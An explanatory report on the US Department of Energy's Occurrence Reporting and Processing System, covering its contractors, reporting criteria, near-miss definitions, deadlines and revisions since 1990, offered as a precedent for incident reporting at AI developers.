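# Occurrence reporting and lessons-learned systems at US Department of Energy laboratories, as a precedent for AI developers

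## What is DOE's occurrence reporting system, and who takes part in it?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns seventeen national laboratories, the plants that build and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and the contaminated sites left by earlier weapons production. Since 1990 it has required the organizations that run these places to report accidents, equipment failures, breaches of safety limits and some near misses to a central unclassified database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS). *General Occurrence Reporting Training* (Ruocco, 2018), a set of slides for DOE and contractor staff, puts the total at more than 72,000 reports by August 2018. DOE's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) gives a total of 4,027 for the four fiscal years to September 2025, or about a thousand a year. For an AI developer that wants its staff to report failures, ORPS is a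 long-running example of research laboratories, as well as factories, reporting their mistakes outside the organization.

### The DOE complex and its contractors

The DOE complex consists of the department's laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites. DOE owns the land and most of the buildings, but a contractor (a company, a university or a consortium) runs nearly every site and employs most of the people there. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one of the seventeen laboratories run by federal employees.

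The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The Army needed reactors and a weapons laboratory sooner than it could build a civil service to run them, so it hired the University of California to operate Los Alamos and the chemical company DuPont to build and operate the plutonium plant at Hanford. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the model after the war, and DOE inherited it in 1977. Contractors can recruit scientists outside federal pay scales and bring their own managers. The government still owns the sites, controls the budget and is responsible for what happens there, so it needs a way to find out what happens.

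DOE's orders bind its own employees directly. They apply to contractors through an attachment called the Contractor Requirements Document, which DOE's contracting officers write into the contract for each site. For example, the University of California's contract to run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) lists the order on occurrence reporting in *Section J, Appendix I*. If DOE cancels an order, the contractor must still meet the requirements in its contract until the two parties change it.

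That last rule matters now because DOE announced on 13 August 2026, in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), that it had updated the directives for its laboratories, plants and sites. DOE revised or cancelled about 58 of them, including 34 in Berkeley Lab's contract, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The roles and definitions below come from DOE Order 232.2A, *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), which took effect in October 2017 and received a minor change in 2019.

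### Event, condition, occurrence, near miss

The 2017 order defines an event as something significant that happens in real time, such as a pipe breaking, a valve failing or a worker falling. A condition is a state that somebody finds, such as an error in a safety calculation, and it may have existed for years. Either one is an occurrence if it harms, or may harm, workers, the public, property, the environment or DOE's mission. Because this definition is so broad, DOE requires reports only of occurrences that meet at least one of its specific criteria. From here on, "occurrence" means the reportable kind.

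A barrier is any physical or administrative control that separates a person from a hazard, such as a guard rail, gloves, a written procedure, a supervisor or a warning light. DOE counts an event as a near miss only if something unexpected physically happened, no barrier stopped it from causing a reportable injury, and luck was the main reason nobody was hurt.

A wrench that falls from a scaffold and lands on bare floor beside a worker is a near miss. If a net catches the wrench, the near-miss criterion does not apply because the net worked, even if it was the last of three protections and the other two had failed. The definition also covers only injuries, so it excludes an oil tank that almost overflowed into a river. A manager may still report either case as a "management concern", a criterion that depends on judgement.

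### The path of a report

In one of Ruocco's training examples, an operator sees a puddle in a hallway, thinks it odd, gets distracted by another task, and later tells a supervisor. The supervisor goes to look and realizes the water is leaking from a credited system, meaning one that the facility's approved safety analysis relies on. Ruocco counts the supervisor's realization as the moment of discovery, so the reporting clock starts then, and the operator's delay, however long, does not count against the deadline. Under the 2017 order, discovery happens when facility staff "become aware of an event or condition", so a stricter reader could start the clock when the operator saw the puddle.

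The matter now goes to the Facility Manager, usually a contractor employee, who has direct line responsibility for operating the facility and the authority to order physical changes to it. The Facility Manager's organization has two hours from discovery to decide whether the leak meets a criterion and, if it does, which report level applies (High, Low or Informational). When the facts are unclear, Ruocco advises assuming the more serious reading and downgrading later. The Facility Manager also has to find the causes, fix them, and send the report.

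The person who judges whether an event is reportable also answers for the facility where it happened. That person knows the equipment best and can change it fastest, but the arrangement relies heavily on their candour. At Berkeley Lab, the division directors, who head the scientific departments, usually act as Facility Managers. Under the laboratory's safety manual, as revised in May 2024, a scientific division may make its own first assessment, but it must tell the safety staff, who either confirm it or discuss it with the division until they agree. If a criterion is open to interpretation, the director makes the final decision. The laboratory records events that fall short of DOE's criteria in a separate category, "subORPS", for tracking and trends.

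The first person at DOE to read a report is the Facility Representative, whom the local DOE office assigns to monitor a facility and to be the main contact for the people operating it. A DOE office may instead name a Designated DOE Representative with the same duties under the order. DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), approved on 5 August as part of this summer's revisions, still requires field offices to assign Facility Representatives. It applies to nuclear facilities in DOE's three hazard categories, and program offices can extend it to others.

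The Facility Representative hears of the leak by phone or email, within hours or by the end of the next business day depending on its level. If the report is rated High, the representative must later approve or reject the final version based on whether it complies with the 2017 order. For events at every level, the representative must also judge whether the contractor assessed their significance acceptably, but the order leaves final approval of Low and Informational reports to local procedures. High reports made up 369 of the 4,027 reports in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, about 9%.

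The contractor enters a written report in ORPS, where headquarters staff can read it. The report number identifies the offices and facility responsible. One of Ruocco's examples begins SC-ORO--ORNL-X10NUCLEAR-2018, which gives the Office of Science at headquarters, DOE's Oak Ridge field office, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the facility there and the year. The Office of Science is a program office, one of the headquarters branches that fund and direct work at the sites. Program offices must review the reports from their facilities and look for weaknesses that need further study. A separate headquarters office for environment, health, safety and security runs the database and alerts the program offices concerned to trends that span several programs.

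DOE also makes each Facility Manager responsible for getting reports from other organizations to the right people in the facility and for using them to improve operations.

It is less clear whether the public can read the reports. Under the 2017 order, whoever writes a report is to check that it is suitable for public release, and DOE is to post the final version automatically. Yet Ruocco explains that the database is open only to users with a federal identity badge and a need to know, and DOE says on the program's web page that, for security purposes, it restricts access to occurrence reports to approved department and contractor staff. Perhaps the order describes clearance for release and the web page describes actual access. Either way, an outsider should not count on being able to read the reports.

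### The databases beside ORPS

DOE keeps several other records, and one accident can land in more than one of them. In an archived list from 2004, DOE's *ES&H Corporate Reporting Databases*, the department described the two that people most easily confuse with ORPS:

- The Computerized Accident/Incident Reporting System holds records of injuries, illnesses and other accidents during DOE work.
- The Noncompliance Tracking System is where contractors report possible violations of nuclear safety requirements, and DOE's enforcement staff use it.

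DOE sites share lessons learned through OPEXShare, a newer web platform where DOE also posts a daily summary of new occurrence reports. In another of Ruocco's examples, a worker slips on black ice and breaks an ankle. That accident would belong in ORPS and in the injury records, and also in OPEXShare if someone thought others could learn from it.

Contractors must not enter classified information in ORPS, and if an occurrence involves any, they write a sanitized version. They report security incidents elsewhere unless the incidents also have consequences that meet an ORPS criterion, and they may not even refer to a counterintelligence case in the database.

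### Notice and learning

In the 2017 order, DOE gives two purposes for occurrence reporting. It wants its officials to hear about events that could harm people, the environment, its missions or its credibility, and it wants the organization to learn. The learning purpose is part of Integrated Safety Management, DOE's framework for building hazard analysis, controls and feedback into all work.

DOE's initial notification suits a manager who needs a short report at once, even if it is partly wrong. It lists the event's category and the criteria it met, what happened and where, when somebody discovered it, its effect on operations, and the immediate actions. It leaves out causes, which cannot be established within a few hours of discovery. An engineer at another laboratory who wants to avoid the same accident hardly needs a quick report, but does need one that covers the causes, the repairs,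 and whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

ORPS lets contractors file a report in stages. For High reports, the contractor files a notice within two business days and a final version, with any identified causes and corrective actions, within sixty calendar days. For Low and Informational reports, one written notice, due in ten business days, can serve as the final report, and Ruocco lists causes, corrective actions and lessons learned among the optional parts. DOE's rules therefore did not require a cause for the 3,658 reports below High in the last four fiscal years. In its review of those years, DOE warns that ORPS data alone cannot explain why events occur.

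Severity is a sensible basis for deciding whom to notify immediately, but a poor guide to which events are worth learning from, because a falling wrench that misses a worker is as instructive as one that hits. DOE partly acknowledges this. Near misses are classed as Informational, and one test for that level is whether a report "provides potential learning opportunities for others". But the 2017 order also allows program offices to keep Informational reports in a site's local issues management system instead of ORPS. Berkeley Lab does this only for events that are unlikely to be of value to the rest of the complex, and only when the local DOE office agrees. Other sites may interpret the permission more broadly. DOE counted 288 near misses in ORPS over the four years, and it expects that the true number of Informational events is higher than the database shows.

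Learning from many reports together also requires different sites to classify similar events alike. In guidance on an earlier version of the rules, DOE called consistent reporting across its sites essential for finding trends. Consistency matters much less for alerting managers, who can act on a single report however its author labelled it. The management-concern criterion helps with alerts because it lets a site report a problem no rule foresaw, but two managers may use it quite differently, which makes reports harder to compare. Berkeley Lab puts about 30% of its reportable occurrences in this category.

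DOE's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) shows what remains of an occurrence reporting order when notification is its only aim. DOE approved the order in August 2025 to replace Order 232.2A (2017) at facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy. The new objective keeps the sentence about notifying DOE personnel but omits the one about organizational learning. The order also drops the criteria for near misses and management concerns. The 2017 order required heads of field offices to "ensure" that reports from elsewhere reached the people who could use them, while the 2025 order requires them to "consider whether" this happens. Sites may still include learning requirements in their local procedures.

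### Why a laboratory and a plutonium plant share one system

Berkeley Lab reports into ORPS even though it is not a nuclear facility and its work has little in common with plutonium processing. The first reason is legal. The 2017 order applies to every branch of the department, with a separate arrangement only for the naval reactor program, and DOE defines "facility" broadly enough to include accelerators, fusion experiments, reactors, coal plants and windmills.

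A shared system is practical because much of what hurts people is the same at every site. Hazardous energy, DOE's term for sources such as live circuits, pressurized gas, steam and moving machinery, produced 791 reports in fiscal 2022 to 2025, more than any other subgroup of criteria. The whole group for contamination and radiation control produced 165. An electrician at a physics laboratory and one at a weapons plant can make the same mistake with the same kind of switch, and separate systems would hide that.

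Sites that share the database need not use all of DOE's reporting criteria, which fall into ten groups. Berkeley Lab, for example, does not use the criteria on nuclear safety analysis and nuclear explosives, but does use those on fires, injuries, hazardous energy, environmental releases and radioactive contamination. In the four-year count, the Office of Science, which funds most of the basic research laboratories, accounted for 519 reports, or 13%. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for weapons, accounted for 1,814, and the cleanup program for 1,278.

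DOE cautions against using those totals to rank its program offices, which differ in hazards, pace of work and reporting habits. The table also does not adjust for hours worked or site size. A laboratory may have a low count because it is safe, because it is small, or because it reports less.

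## What must be reported, and how quickly?

DOE Order 232.2A lists 70 criteria that make an event or condition reportable and assigns each criterion a fixed report level. Once a Facility Manager matches an event to a criterion, that criterion's report level determines the deadlines. The criteria and deadlines below come from the 2017 order, as lightly amended in 2019.

### Ten groups of criteria

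DOE sorts the criteria into ten groups. Twenty-nine are High, 21 are Low and 20 are Informational.

| Group | High | Low | Informational | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational emergencies | 1 | 0 | 0 | An emergency declared under DOE's emergency management order (High) |
| 2. Personnel safety and health | 8 | 4 | 2 | An injury that keeps one person in hospital for five days (High) |
| 3. Nuclear safety basis | 5 | 3 | 1 | A breach of a nuclear facility's technical safety requirements (High) |
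| 4. Facility status | 2 | 4 | 4 | Discovery of a counterfeit part in a nuclear safety system (Low) |
| 5. Environmental | 2 | 1 | 3 | A release of more than 100 gallons of oil (Informational) |
| 6. Contamination and radiation control | 8 | 5 | 1 | Radioactive contamination above the limit on a worker's clothes, off site (High) |
| 7. Nuclear explosive safety | 2 | 1 | 0 | Damage that makes a nuclear explosive unsafe (High) |
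| 8. Packaging and transportation | 1 | 3 | 5 | A truck driver's unauthorized change of route with hazardous cargo (Informational) |
| 9. Noncompliance notifications | 0 | 0 | 1 | A written notice of violation from an outside regulator (Informational) |
| 10. Management concerns and issues | 0 | 0 | 3 | A near miss to an injury (Informational) |
| Total | 29 | 21 | 20 | |

The "safety basis" in Group 3 is the set of analyses and controls that DOE relies on when it allows a nuclear facility to run. Sites without nuclear facilities can ignore that group and several criteria in other groups. Berkeley Lab marks 20 of the 70 criteria as not applicable to its work.

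Each criterion has a short code. In 2D(1), for example, the 2 is the group, D is the subgroup for hazardous energy, and the 1 is the item within it. If an event meets several criteria, the contractor records all of them and the event takes the highest level among them. Ruocco gives the example of a grass fire that came within 300 yards of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository in New Mexico. Two firefighters suffered second-degree burns over 10% of their bodies, and the shift manager declared an operational emergency and evacuated the site. The event counts as High because of the operational emergency. It also met three lower criteria: the burns (Low), a wildland fire that threatened a facility (Informational) and likely public concern (Informational).

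DOE describes the levels in general terms. The High level covers events that harmed people, the environment or other interests, broke rules in a way that could have caused harm, threatened to interrupt the mission, or showed that safety had declined enough to need prompt management attention. Low events may also involve injuries, releases or damage, but DOE can wait longer for a written report. Informational events raise a concern or could provide lessons for others.

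An event with a minor injury can be assigned a higher level than one with a serious injury. In one of Ruocco's case studies, an operator felt a mild shock in the thumb while plugging in an electric fan with a frayed cord. The site nurse checked the operator, who went back to work. The event is High because any unexpected personal contact with a hazardous energy source is. A worker who slips on ice and needs surgery on a broken ankle falls under a Low criterion, unless the hospital stay lasts at least five days. DOE does not explain this ranking in the order. Presumably, even a mild shock ranks High because the person has touched a source that could have killed them, and may have survived only because their skin was dry or the contact was short.

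### Exact thresholds and open ones

Most of the criteria depend on facts that two people would judge alike, and Berkeley Lab says this makes categorization, the step of matching an event to the criteria, straightforward. One part of criterion 2A(5) applies to "second or third-degree burns, affecting more than five percent of the body surface". A release of sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas and strong greenhouse gas, becomes reportable at 115 pounds. Contamination discovered on site, outside the areas that staff routinely monitor for it, is rated Low if it exceeds ten times a reference value and High if it exceeds a hundred times that value. Such contamination is rated only Informational if it is left over from old operations unrelated to current work.

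DOE's definitions make some reporting criteria more precise than they look. Criterion 2C(1) covers "Any unplanned explosion that disrupts normal operations". DOE defines an explosion as a sudden, rapid release of energy that produces potentially damaging pressures, so a burst gas cylinder can qualify without any flame. Operations count as disrupted when an alarm, an emergency response, an evacuation or an order to shelter suspends an activity for any length of time, even two minutes.

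DOE took many of its numerical reporting thresholds from regulations that already applied to the sites. The contamination values come from the federal rule on occupational radiation protection, the chemical release quantities from federal environmental rules, and several transport triggers from the Department of Transportation. An AI developer writing its own criteria could borrow far fewer, because regulators have set very few numerical limits on how an AI system may behave.

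Other criteria leave much more to judgement. Criterion 4B(4) applies to an operational event that had "an adverse effect on safety". DOE gives examples, such as an accidental shutdown or a liquid pumped to the wrong place, but says the list is not complete. Criterion 10(3) applies to occurrences that may worry state, tribal or local officials, the press or the public, that could damage DOE's credibility, or that may lead to questions from headquarters. A manager has two hours to decide whether this criterion applies, which requires predicting how other people will react.

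Exact criteria can cause trouble too. In 2012 contractors sent DOE questions about the previous order, which DOE answered in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions on DOE O 232.2* (2013). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a task group of contractors asked what to do if an injury's first diagnosis was not reportable but a diagnosis months later was. DOE answered that the criterion covers diagnoses made within 21 calendar days of the event, a limit it had agreed with the task group so that reports would be timely. The task group also asked whether only injuries during planned work counted. DOE said that what a person was doing when they got hurt makes no difference. Another question was what "fire emergency" meant in one of the order's fire criteria. DOE answered with its own definition and a definition of fire from one of its technical standards.

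DOE later wrote the 21-day limit and the definition of fire into the 2017 order, and dropped "fire emergency" from the criterion. If a corrected diagnosis changes the treatment, for example after a misread X-ray, the contractor must reassess whether the injury is reportable, even if the 21 days have passed.

DOE can also add a criterion without reissuing the order. In September 2021 the deputy secretary told sites to report any spill of firefighting foam containing PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Contractors had to report such spills under a new criterion, 5A(5), from 15 December, according to DOE's *Aqueous Film-Forming Foam (AFFF) Releases or Spills to the Environment* (2021). Berkeley Lab lists it as a Low criterion with no minimum quantity, so even a cupful of foam must be reported, although a 90-gallon oil spill may not have to be. The addition brings the number of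 criteria in use to 71.

### The deadlines

DOE sets the following reporting deadlines. "Business days" are Monday to Friday, roughly 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time, even at a facility that operates all night.

| Step | High | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorize the event (from discovery) | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Notify the Facility Representative (from categorization) | 2 hours | 2 hours | Close of the next business day |
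| Submit a written report to ORPS (from categorization) | Close of business, 2 business days | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Submit a final report (from categorization) | 60 calendar days | Written report can be final | Written report can be final |
| DOE review of the final report | 14 calendar days; if DOE rejects it, the contractor has 21 more to resubmit | Local procedures | Local procedures |

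A contractor that meets both deadlines therefore makes its first call to DOE within four hours of discovering a High or Low event. A High event at midnight on Saturday has the same limit. For an Informational event on Friday evening, the contractor can wait until the close of business on Monday.

DOE qualifies all of these time limits with "or as soon thereafter as reasonably possible." It also requires contractors to ensure that reporting does not interfere with making the facility safe.

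The first deadline is to categorize an event or condition within two hours of discovery. Discovery is when facility staff become aware of it. DOE stresses that discovery is not when somebody determines that the event is reportable. Otherwise, a manager could take three days to decide and still meet the deadline.

The definition of facility staff leaves some room for interpretation, since it covers people assigned to the facility who are also familiar with the area concerned. A visiting student who sees a puddle might not start the reporting clock, but the technician who runs that room should. In a second example from Ruocco, an operator notices the level falling in a tank that should not be draining. Ruocco reads the rule as generously here as with the puddle in the hallway, and counts the event as discovered only when the supervisor has reviewed it. With an attentive supervisor, the delay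 between noticing and discovery is a few minutes, but it could be a whole shift.

*Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS) Reporting Process* (Ruocco, 2018) lists the times of discovery and categorization as separate required fields on the report form, so a reader can calculate how long the categorization decision took. But the contractor supplies both times. If an operator mentioned a falling tank level at nine and the supervisor understood what it meant at noon, the form will list noon as the time of discovery unless the writer of the report decides otherwise.

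A few criteria have their own timing rules. If staff lose track of radioactive material above a certain amount, the lapse becomes reportable after 24 hours, which must include a business day so that someone can look for the material during working hours. After a possible radiation exposure, staff must promptly decide whether it is reportable, using field instruments if personal dosimeter results are not ready. They may reverse that decision once the dose is confirmed.

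DOE expects some early judgements to be wrong. The contractor must re-evaluate the category as it learns more, and must notify the Facility Representative again if the category changes or conditions get worse.

The written report must describe what happened and list the reporting criteria, the people notified and any subcontractors involved. DOE wants the first paragraph to tell a general reader the essentials of the event, and Ruocco recommends writing it in newspaper style. Where possible, the report must also give the size of the release, dose or damage, not just say that it exceeded a limit. For a counterfeit or defective part, the contractor must give the manufacturer, the model and part numbers, the quantity and how it was found. Another site would need these details to search its own stores.

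Contractors can still update a report after submitting the final version, for instance to add corrective actions.

### One live circuit, three outcomes

Suppose a researcher at a DOE physics laboratory that follows the 2017 order is replacing a part in a power supply on Thursday 6 March 2025. At 14:00 she touches a terminal she believes is dead and gets a shock. She works in the facility and knows the equipment, so the event counts as discovered at 14:00. At 14:20 she tells her supervisor, who sends her to the nurse and calls the Facility Manager.

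The Facility Manager's organization has until 16:00 to categorize the event. At 15:30 it settles on criterion 2D(1), unexpected or unintended personal contact with a hazardous energy source, which is High. The rest of the schedule runs from 15:30:

- By 17:30 somebody must call or email the Facility Representative.
- By close of business on Monday 10 March the contractor must have a written report in ORPS.
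- By close of business on 5 May, 60 calendar days after categorization, it must submit the final report.
- If the contractor uses all that time, the Facility Representative has until 19 May to approve or reject the report. If the answer comes on the last day and is a rejection, the revised version is due on 9 June, 95 days after the shock.

If the researcher had dismissed the tingle and not mentioned it until Friday morning, the laboratory would already have missed the 16:00 deadline under a strict reading of "discovery". It would then have had to rely on the "as soon thereafter" clause.

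If the researcher had started the job but, before touching the terminal, had seen that a meter connected to it read 120 volts and left it alone, the event would fall under 2D(2), which is Low. That criterion covers the discovery of an uncontrolled hazardous energy source. It also covers any failure to follow a prescribed procedure for controlling hazardous energy, if the failure could have exposed a worker. The laboratory would still have to categorize the event by 16:00 and call DOE within two hours of doing so, but its written report would not be due until Thursday 20 March and could also be the final one. The Facility Representative would not have to approve it unless local procedures required it.

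In the final version, an electrician tests the terminal with a voltmeter before anyone has authorized the work, and finds it live. This is a zero-energy check, and 2D(2) excludes discoveries made by such checks and by other precautionary investigations before work is authorized. The laboratory does not have to report the discovery unless a manager decides that the live circuit is itself a concern.

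The same faulty circuit can thus produce a High report, a Low report or no report. The exclusion depends on when workers make the check as well as on what they find. A DOE safety notice (2020) covers 163 electrical events that sites reported under the two criteria between May 2019 and March 2020, and describes eight of them. In one, two electricians at Los Alamos locked out a circuit on 6 February 2020, and one of them confirmed that the equipment was dead. The next day, before reconnecting the wires to a replacement actuator, one of them checked again and found two conductors live at 120 volts. The planners had missed a second supply to the actuator. Nobody touched the live conductors, and the voltage check found the problem, but the exclusion did not apply because the job was already under way. DOE cites the event as an example of how good controls reduce exposure.

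Another of the eight shows that the boundary between High and Low can be unclear. At Idaho National Laboratory in January 2020, a worker cut into a conduit marked with a green flag, which was supposed to mean that electricians had disconnected it. The saw hit a 480-volt conductor, causing sparks and a pop, and the facility lost all power. DOE does not state which of the two criteria the site chose. The worker was holding the saw but did not touch the conductor directly, so a site might reasonably have decided either way on whether this was "personal contact".

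DOE has several exclusions like the one for zero-energy checks. Staff need not report a counterfeit part if they catch it on delivery, or report faulty tooling under the nuclear explosive criteria if they notice it before it enters a nuclear explosive area. In each case, a check caught the problem before it could hurt anybody. These exclusions keep trivial reports out of the database, and probably also keep workers from feeling that a careful test will bring them paperwork. But because of them, ORPS data do not show how often these checks catch something, and therefore how much depends on them. Laboratories that want this information have to keep their own counts.

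An electric shock can also lead to an enforcement investigation outside ORPS. In January 2026, DOE's enforcement office told an electrical subcontractor and the contractor that runs Brookhaven National Laboratory that it intended to investigate a shock at the lab (*Notices of Intent to Investigate, Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC and Delcon Electric*, 2026). The investigation concerns possible violations of the federal rule on worker safety at DOE sites, which applies separately from the reporting order.

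### Near misses and management concerns

Only criterion 10(2) uses the term "near miss", and it covers only events in which, in DOE's words, "happenstance was the main reason the event did not result in a reportable injury". Ruocco's examples are a worker struck or narrowly missed by a moving object, and a worker who comes dangerously close to an active hazard without protection and escapes through luck.

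The condition that no barrier prevented the injury excludes many events, because warnings and supervision count as barriers. Suppose a forklift swings around a corner and misses a technician by a few inches. If the driver never saw her, the event is a near miss under 10(2). If the driver braked because a colleague happened to be looking and shouted, the shout was arguably a warning that worked, and 10(2) does not apply.

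The word "reportable" narrows the criterion further. DOE does not define a reportable injury, but the natural reading is an injury that would meet one of the Group 2 criteria. A simple finger fracture does not meet them, so an event that could have caused nothing worse would not count as a near miss.

Many events that most people would call near misses fall under other criteria, sometimes at a higher level. If a worker almost touches a live conductor, that is a Low event under 2D(2). The most demanding rule concerns criticality accidents, in which nuclear material starts an uncontrolled chain reaction. Under 3C(3), a High report is due once the loss of documented controls has left the facility one failure away from a possible accident. The contractor decides whether to report by counting the controls that remain, so luck plays no part.

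A rule of that kind needs a list of controls written in advance. A nuclear facility has one because DOE requires it, but a machine shop usually has no list this complete for hazards like a falling tool. An AI developer that relies on several layers of safeguards is closer to the nuclear facility if it has written those layers down.

Criterion 10(1) covers an event, a condition or a series of events that meets no other criterion but that the Facility Manager or line management judges to be "of safety significance or of concern for that facility or other facilities". The colleague's shout, the live terminal that a zero-energy check revealed and a series of small leaks, each below the reporting threshold, could all be reported under it.

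However, nothing requires a manager to consider any of these events a concern, and an auditor would struggle to prove that a manager should have. At Berkeley Lab, the division director makes the final decision on such events. If time is short, the safety staff may categorize an event themselves and confirm the choice with the division later, so they can meet the two-hour deadline when the director is unavailable.

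### Events that stay out of the central database

DOE excludes security events from ORPS unless they have other consequences that meet a criterion. A stolen laptop or a cut fence does not qualify by itself, but if the person who cut the fence also started a fire that set off the sprinklers, the fire would be a High event under 2B(2). Ruocco also gives a suspicious package that calls for security measures as an example of an operational emergency, which is reportable under Group 1. Berkeley Lab handles incidents of security concern under a separate plan run by its security division.

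A program office can also let sites keep Informational events in their local issues management systems and out of the central database. This option covers 20 of the 70 criteria, including all three in Group 10, so a program office could keep every near miss and management concern at its sites out of the central database without violating the order. DOE does not say whether the contractor must still call the Facility Representative about Informational events kept in local systems. Ruocco's flowchart has the contractor notify the representative of events at all three levels, which suggests that the call is still required.

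## How have the rules changed since 1990, and what applies now?

DOE has revised its occurrence reporting rules six times since it introduced them in 1990. The 2017 order may be the last version to cover the whole complex. In August 2026 it was removed from the contract for Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, and the contract lists no successor. Each revision changed which events counted, so anyone looking for a trend in ORPS data needs to know when the rules changed.

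### From 1990 to 2011

The order numbers are easy to confuse, partly because Order 231.1A came after Order 232.1A and replaced it.

| Approved | Directive | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Order 5000.3A | First reporting requirements for the whole complex |
| 1993, 1995, 1997 | Orders 5000.3B, 232.1 and 232.1A | Revisions of the same basic model |
| 2003 | Order 231.1A and Manual 231.1-2 | Occurrence reporting joins other safety reporting; criteria fall from 129 to 69 |
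| 2011 | Order 232.2 | Occurrence reporting gets its own order again |
| 2017 | Order 232.2A | Three report levels; more left to local procedures |
| 2025 | NE Order 232.2 | Replaces Order 232.2A for the Office of Nuclear Energy only |

Ruocco's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS) Overview* (2018) says that no revision up to 2011 fundamentally changed the model. The Office of Nuclear Energy, which now has its own separate order, once oversaw the rules for everyone, and DOE's archive lists it as the responsible office for *DOE O 5000.3B Chg 1, Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (1993). By 2011 a headquarters safety office had taken over.

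The largest change before 2017 came in 2003, when DOE moved occurrence reporting into a broader order, *DOE O 231.1A Chg 1, Environment, Safety and Health Reporting*, put the detailed rules in a manual, and cut the number of criteria from 129 to 69. To check the new rules, it ran what it called a back-fit analysis across the complex, which presumably meant sorting past events under the new criteria. Ruocco reports that overall reporting fell by about 25%, but does not make clear whether DOE calculated that figure from old reports or observed it afterwards. The number of criteria fell by 47%, so either the dropped criteria had produced relatively few reports, or many of the events they covered also met one that DOE kept.

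In August 2011 DOE again separated occurrence reporting from the other safety reports, although the old provisions stayed in force until 1 January 2012. DOE's summary of *DOE O 232.2, Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2011) emphasizes organizational learning. In 2017 DOE shifted the order's emphasis back towards notification.

### The 2017 rewrite

In 2016 DOE chose two orders, including the one on occurrence reporting, to test a new way of revising its directives. It gave a team of federal and contractor managers four months, from 4 August to 9 December, to assess and rewrite the occurrence order. DOE approved the revised order in January 2017 and allowed until 1 October for changes to contracts, the database and training.

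According to Ruocco, the main aim was to return the order to its "original role of event notification", while recognizing that the reports were also useful for learning. DOE lengthened the reporting deadlines, changed what a report must contain, and allowed program offices to keep Informational reports out of the central database. It also streamlined the criteria, although the 2017 order has 70 of them, one more than the 2003 rules. The number of criteria is a poor guide to how much a site must report, because one broadly worded criterion can produce more reports than ten narrow ones.

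The old rules graded occurrences by "significance category", with one category for operational emergencies, one for recurring occurrences, and four numbered from 1, the most serious, to 4. For the recurring category, contractors had to review their events periodically and report any pattern of repeated problems as an occurrence. Ten valve leaks, each too small to get much attention alone, could therefore become one report that somebody had to investigate.

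None of the three report levels covers a series of events, because contractors grade events one at a time. A manager may still report a series as a management concern but is not required to. Even for High reports, DOE leaves the method of investigation to local procedures.

There are good arguments for giving sites this discretion. People at a site know their equipment and can match the investigation to the event, and a compulsory search for patterns can easily become routine paperwork. However, nobody can see a pattern in a single notification, and since 2017 DOE's occurrence order has not required contractors to look for patterns. It relies on program offices and headquarters to find them in the reports that reach the database.

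DOE changed the order again in October 2019 to clarify that it does not invoke technical standards (*DOE O 232.2A Chg 1, Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017)). A DOE technical standard is generally voluntary until an order or a contract makes it binding. DOE had listed a standard on causal analysis and the 2011 order as the program's two directives (archived copy of DOE's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing System* page). After the 2019 change, contractors could not read the order as making that standard compulsory.

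Public access has also changed, although it is hard to say when. In September 2018, Ruocco described a public dashboard, updated daily, where people could view and print full final reports from 2005 onwards. DOE now restricts access to approved staff, so it seems to have published final reports, as the 2017 order requires, and later stopped.

### Comparing counts across revisions

Ruocco gives yearly averages for 2012 to 2016, when Order 232.2 applied. DOE has published counts for fiscal 2022 to 2025, when Order 232.2A applied at nearly all sites for nearly all of that period. The table below matches the categories as closely as their labels allow.

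| Reports per year | 2012–2016 | Fiscal 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,105 | 1,007 |
| Near misses | 67 | 72 |
| Fires | 29 | 18 |
| Environmental releases | 62 | 16 |
| Degraded or failed equipment | 136 | 185 |
| Injuries | 108 | 145 |

The earlier and later figures count different things, so they don't show that DOE's sites became much cleaner or that injuries rose by a third. The earlier environmental figure includes radioactive releases, whereas the later one covers only the environmental group of criteria. The earlier injury figure leaves out first-aid cases, and the later one adds exposures to harmful substances. The near-miss figures look similar, but the earlier one includes electrical near misses, many of which now count as hazardous energy events.

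Reports from one site can also shift the totals. Reports of degraded safety equipment at nuclear facilities rose from 195 in fiscal 2022 to 266 in 2023, and fell to 98 by 2025. DOE notes that the 2023 rise coincided with a cluster of reports from one site about faults in a fire protection system.

A change in the reporting threshold can hide a real trend even if the labels stay the same. Suppose sites file 1,000 reports in a year, and DOE then drops criteria that accounted for 250 of them. If events of every kind increase by 20% the next year, sites will file 900 reports, 10% fewer than before, even though safety got worse.

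Analysts can correct for this when the rules narrow, by discarding old reports that no longer qualify, but not when the rules widen, because nobody wrote reports on the events that used to fall outside them. For example, DOE has few central records of firefighting foam spills from before 2021, when it made them reportable. An AI developer could avoid much of this problem by keeping all the raw reports that staff submit, including those it judges not to meet its criteria, and re-sorting them whenever the criteria change.

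The totals since 1990 have a similar problem. Ruocco's *Overview* gives more than 61,000 reports by September 2018, 11,000 fewer than Ruocco's other slides from a month earlier. Neither set explains the difference. If the rate in 2017 and 2018 was close to the average of the previous five years, either total implies that sites filed roughly 2,500 to 3,000 reports a year before 2012, more than twice the recent rate. The cut in 2003 explains part of the fall, and the rest could come from safer work, less work or less reporting.

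### The Office of Nuclear Energy's order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for at least three experimental reactors to start up by 4 July 2026, and DOE created a pilot program to oversee them. DOE then rewrote its directives for work under the Office of Nuclear Energy. It approved that office's own occurrence reporting order in August 2025 and made a minor change to it in October. The order covers all the office's facilities and activities, including the nuclear activities the office authorizes, except those that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates.

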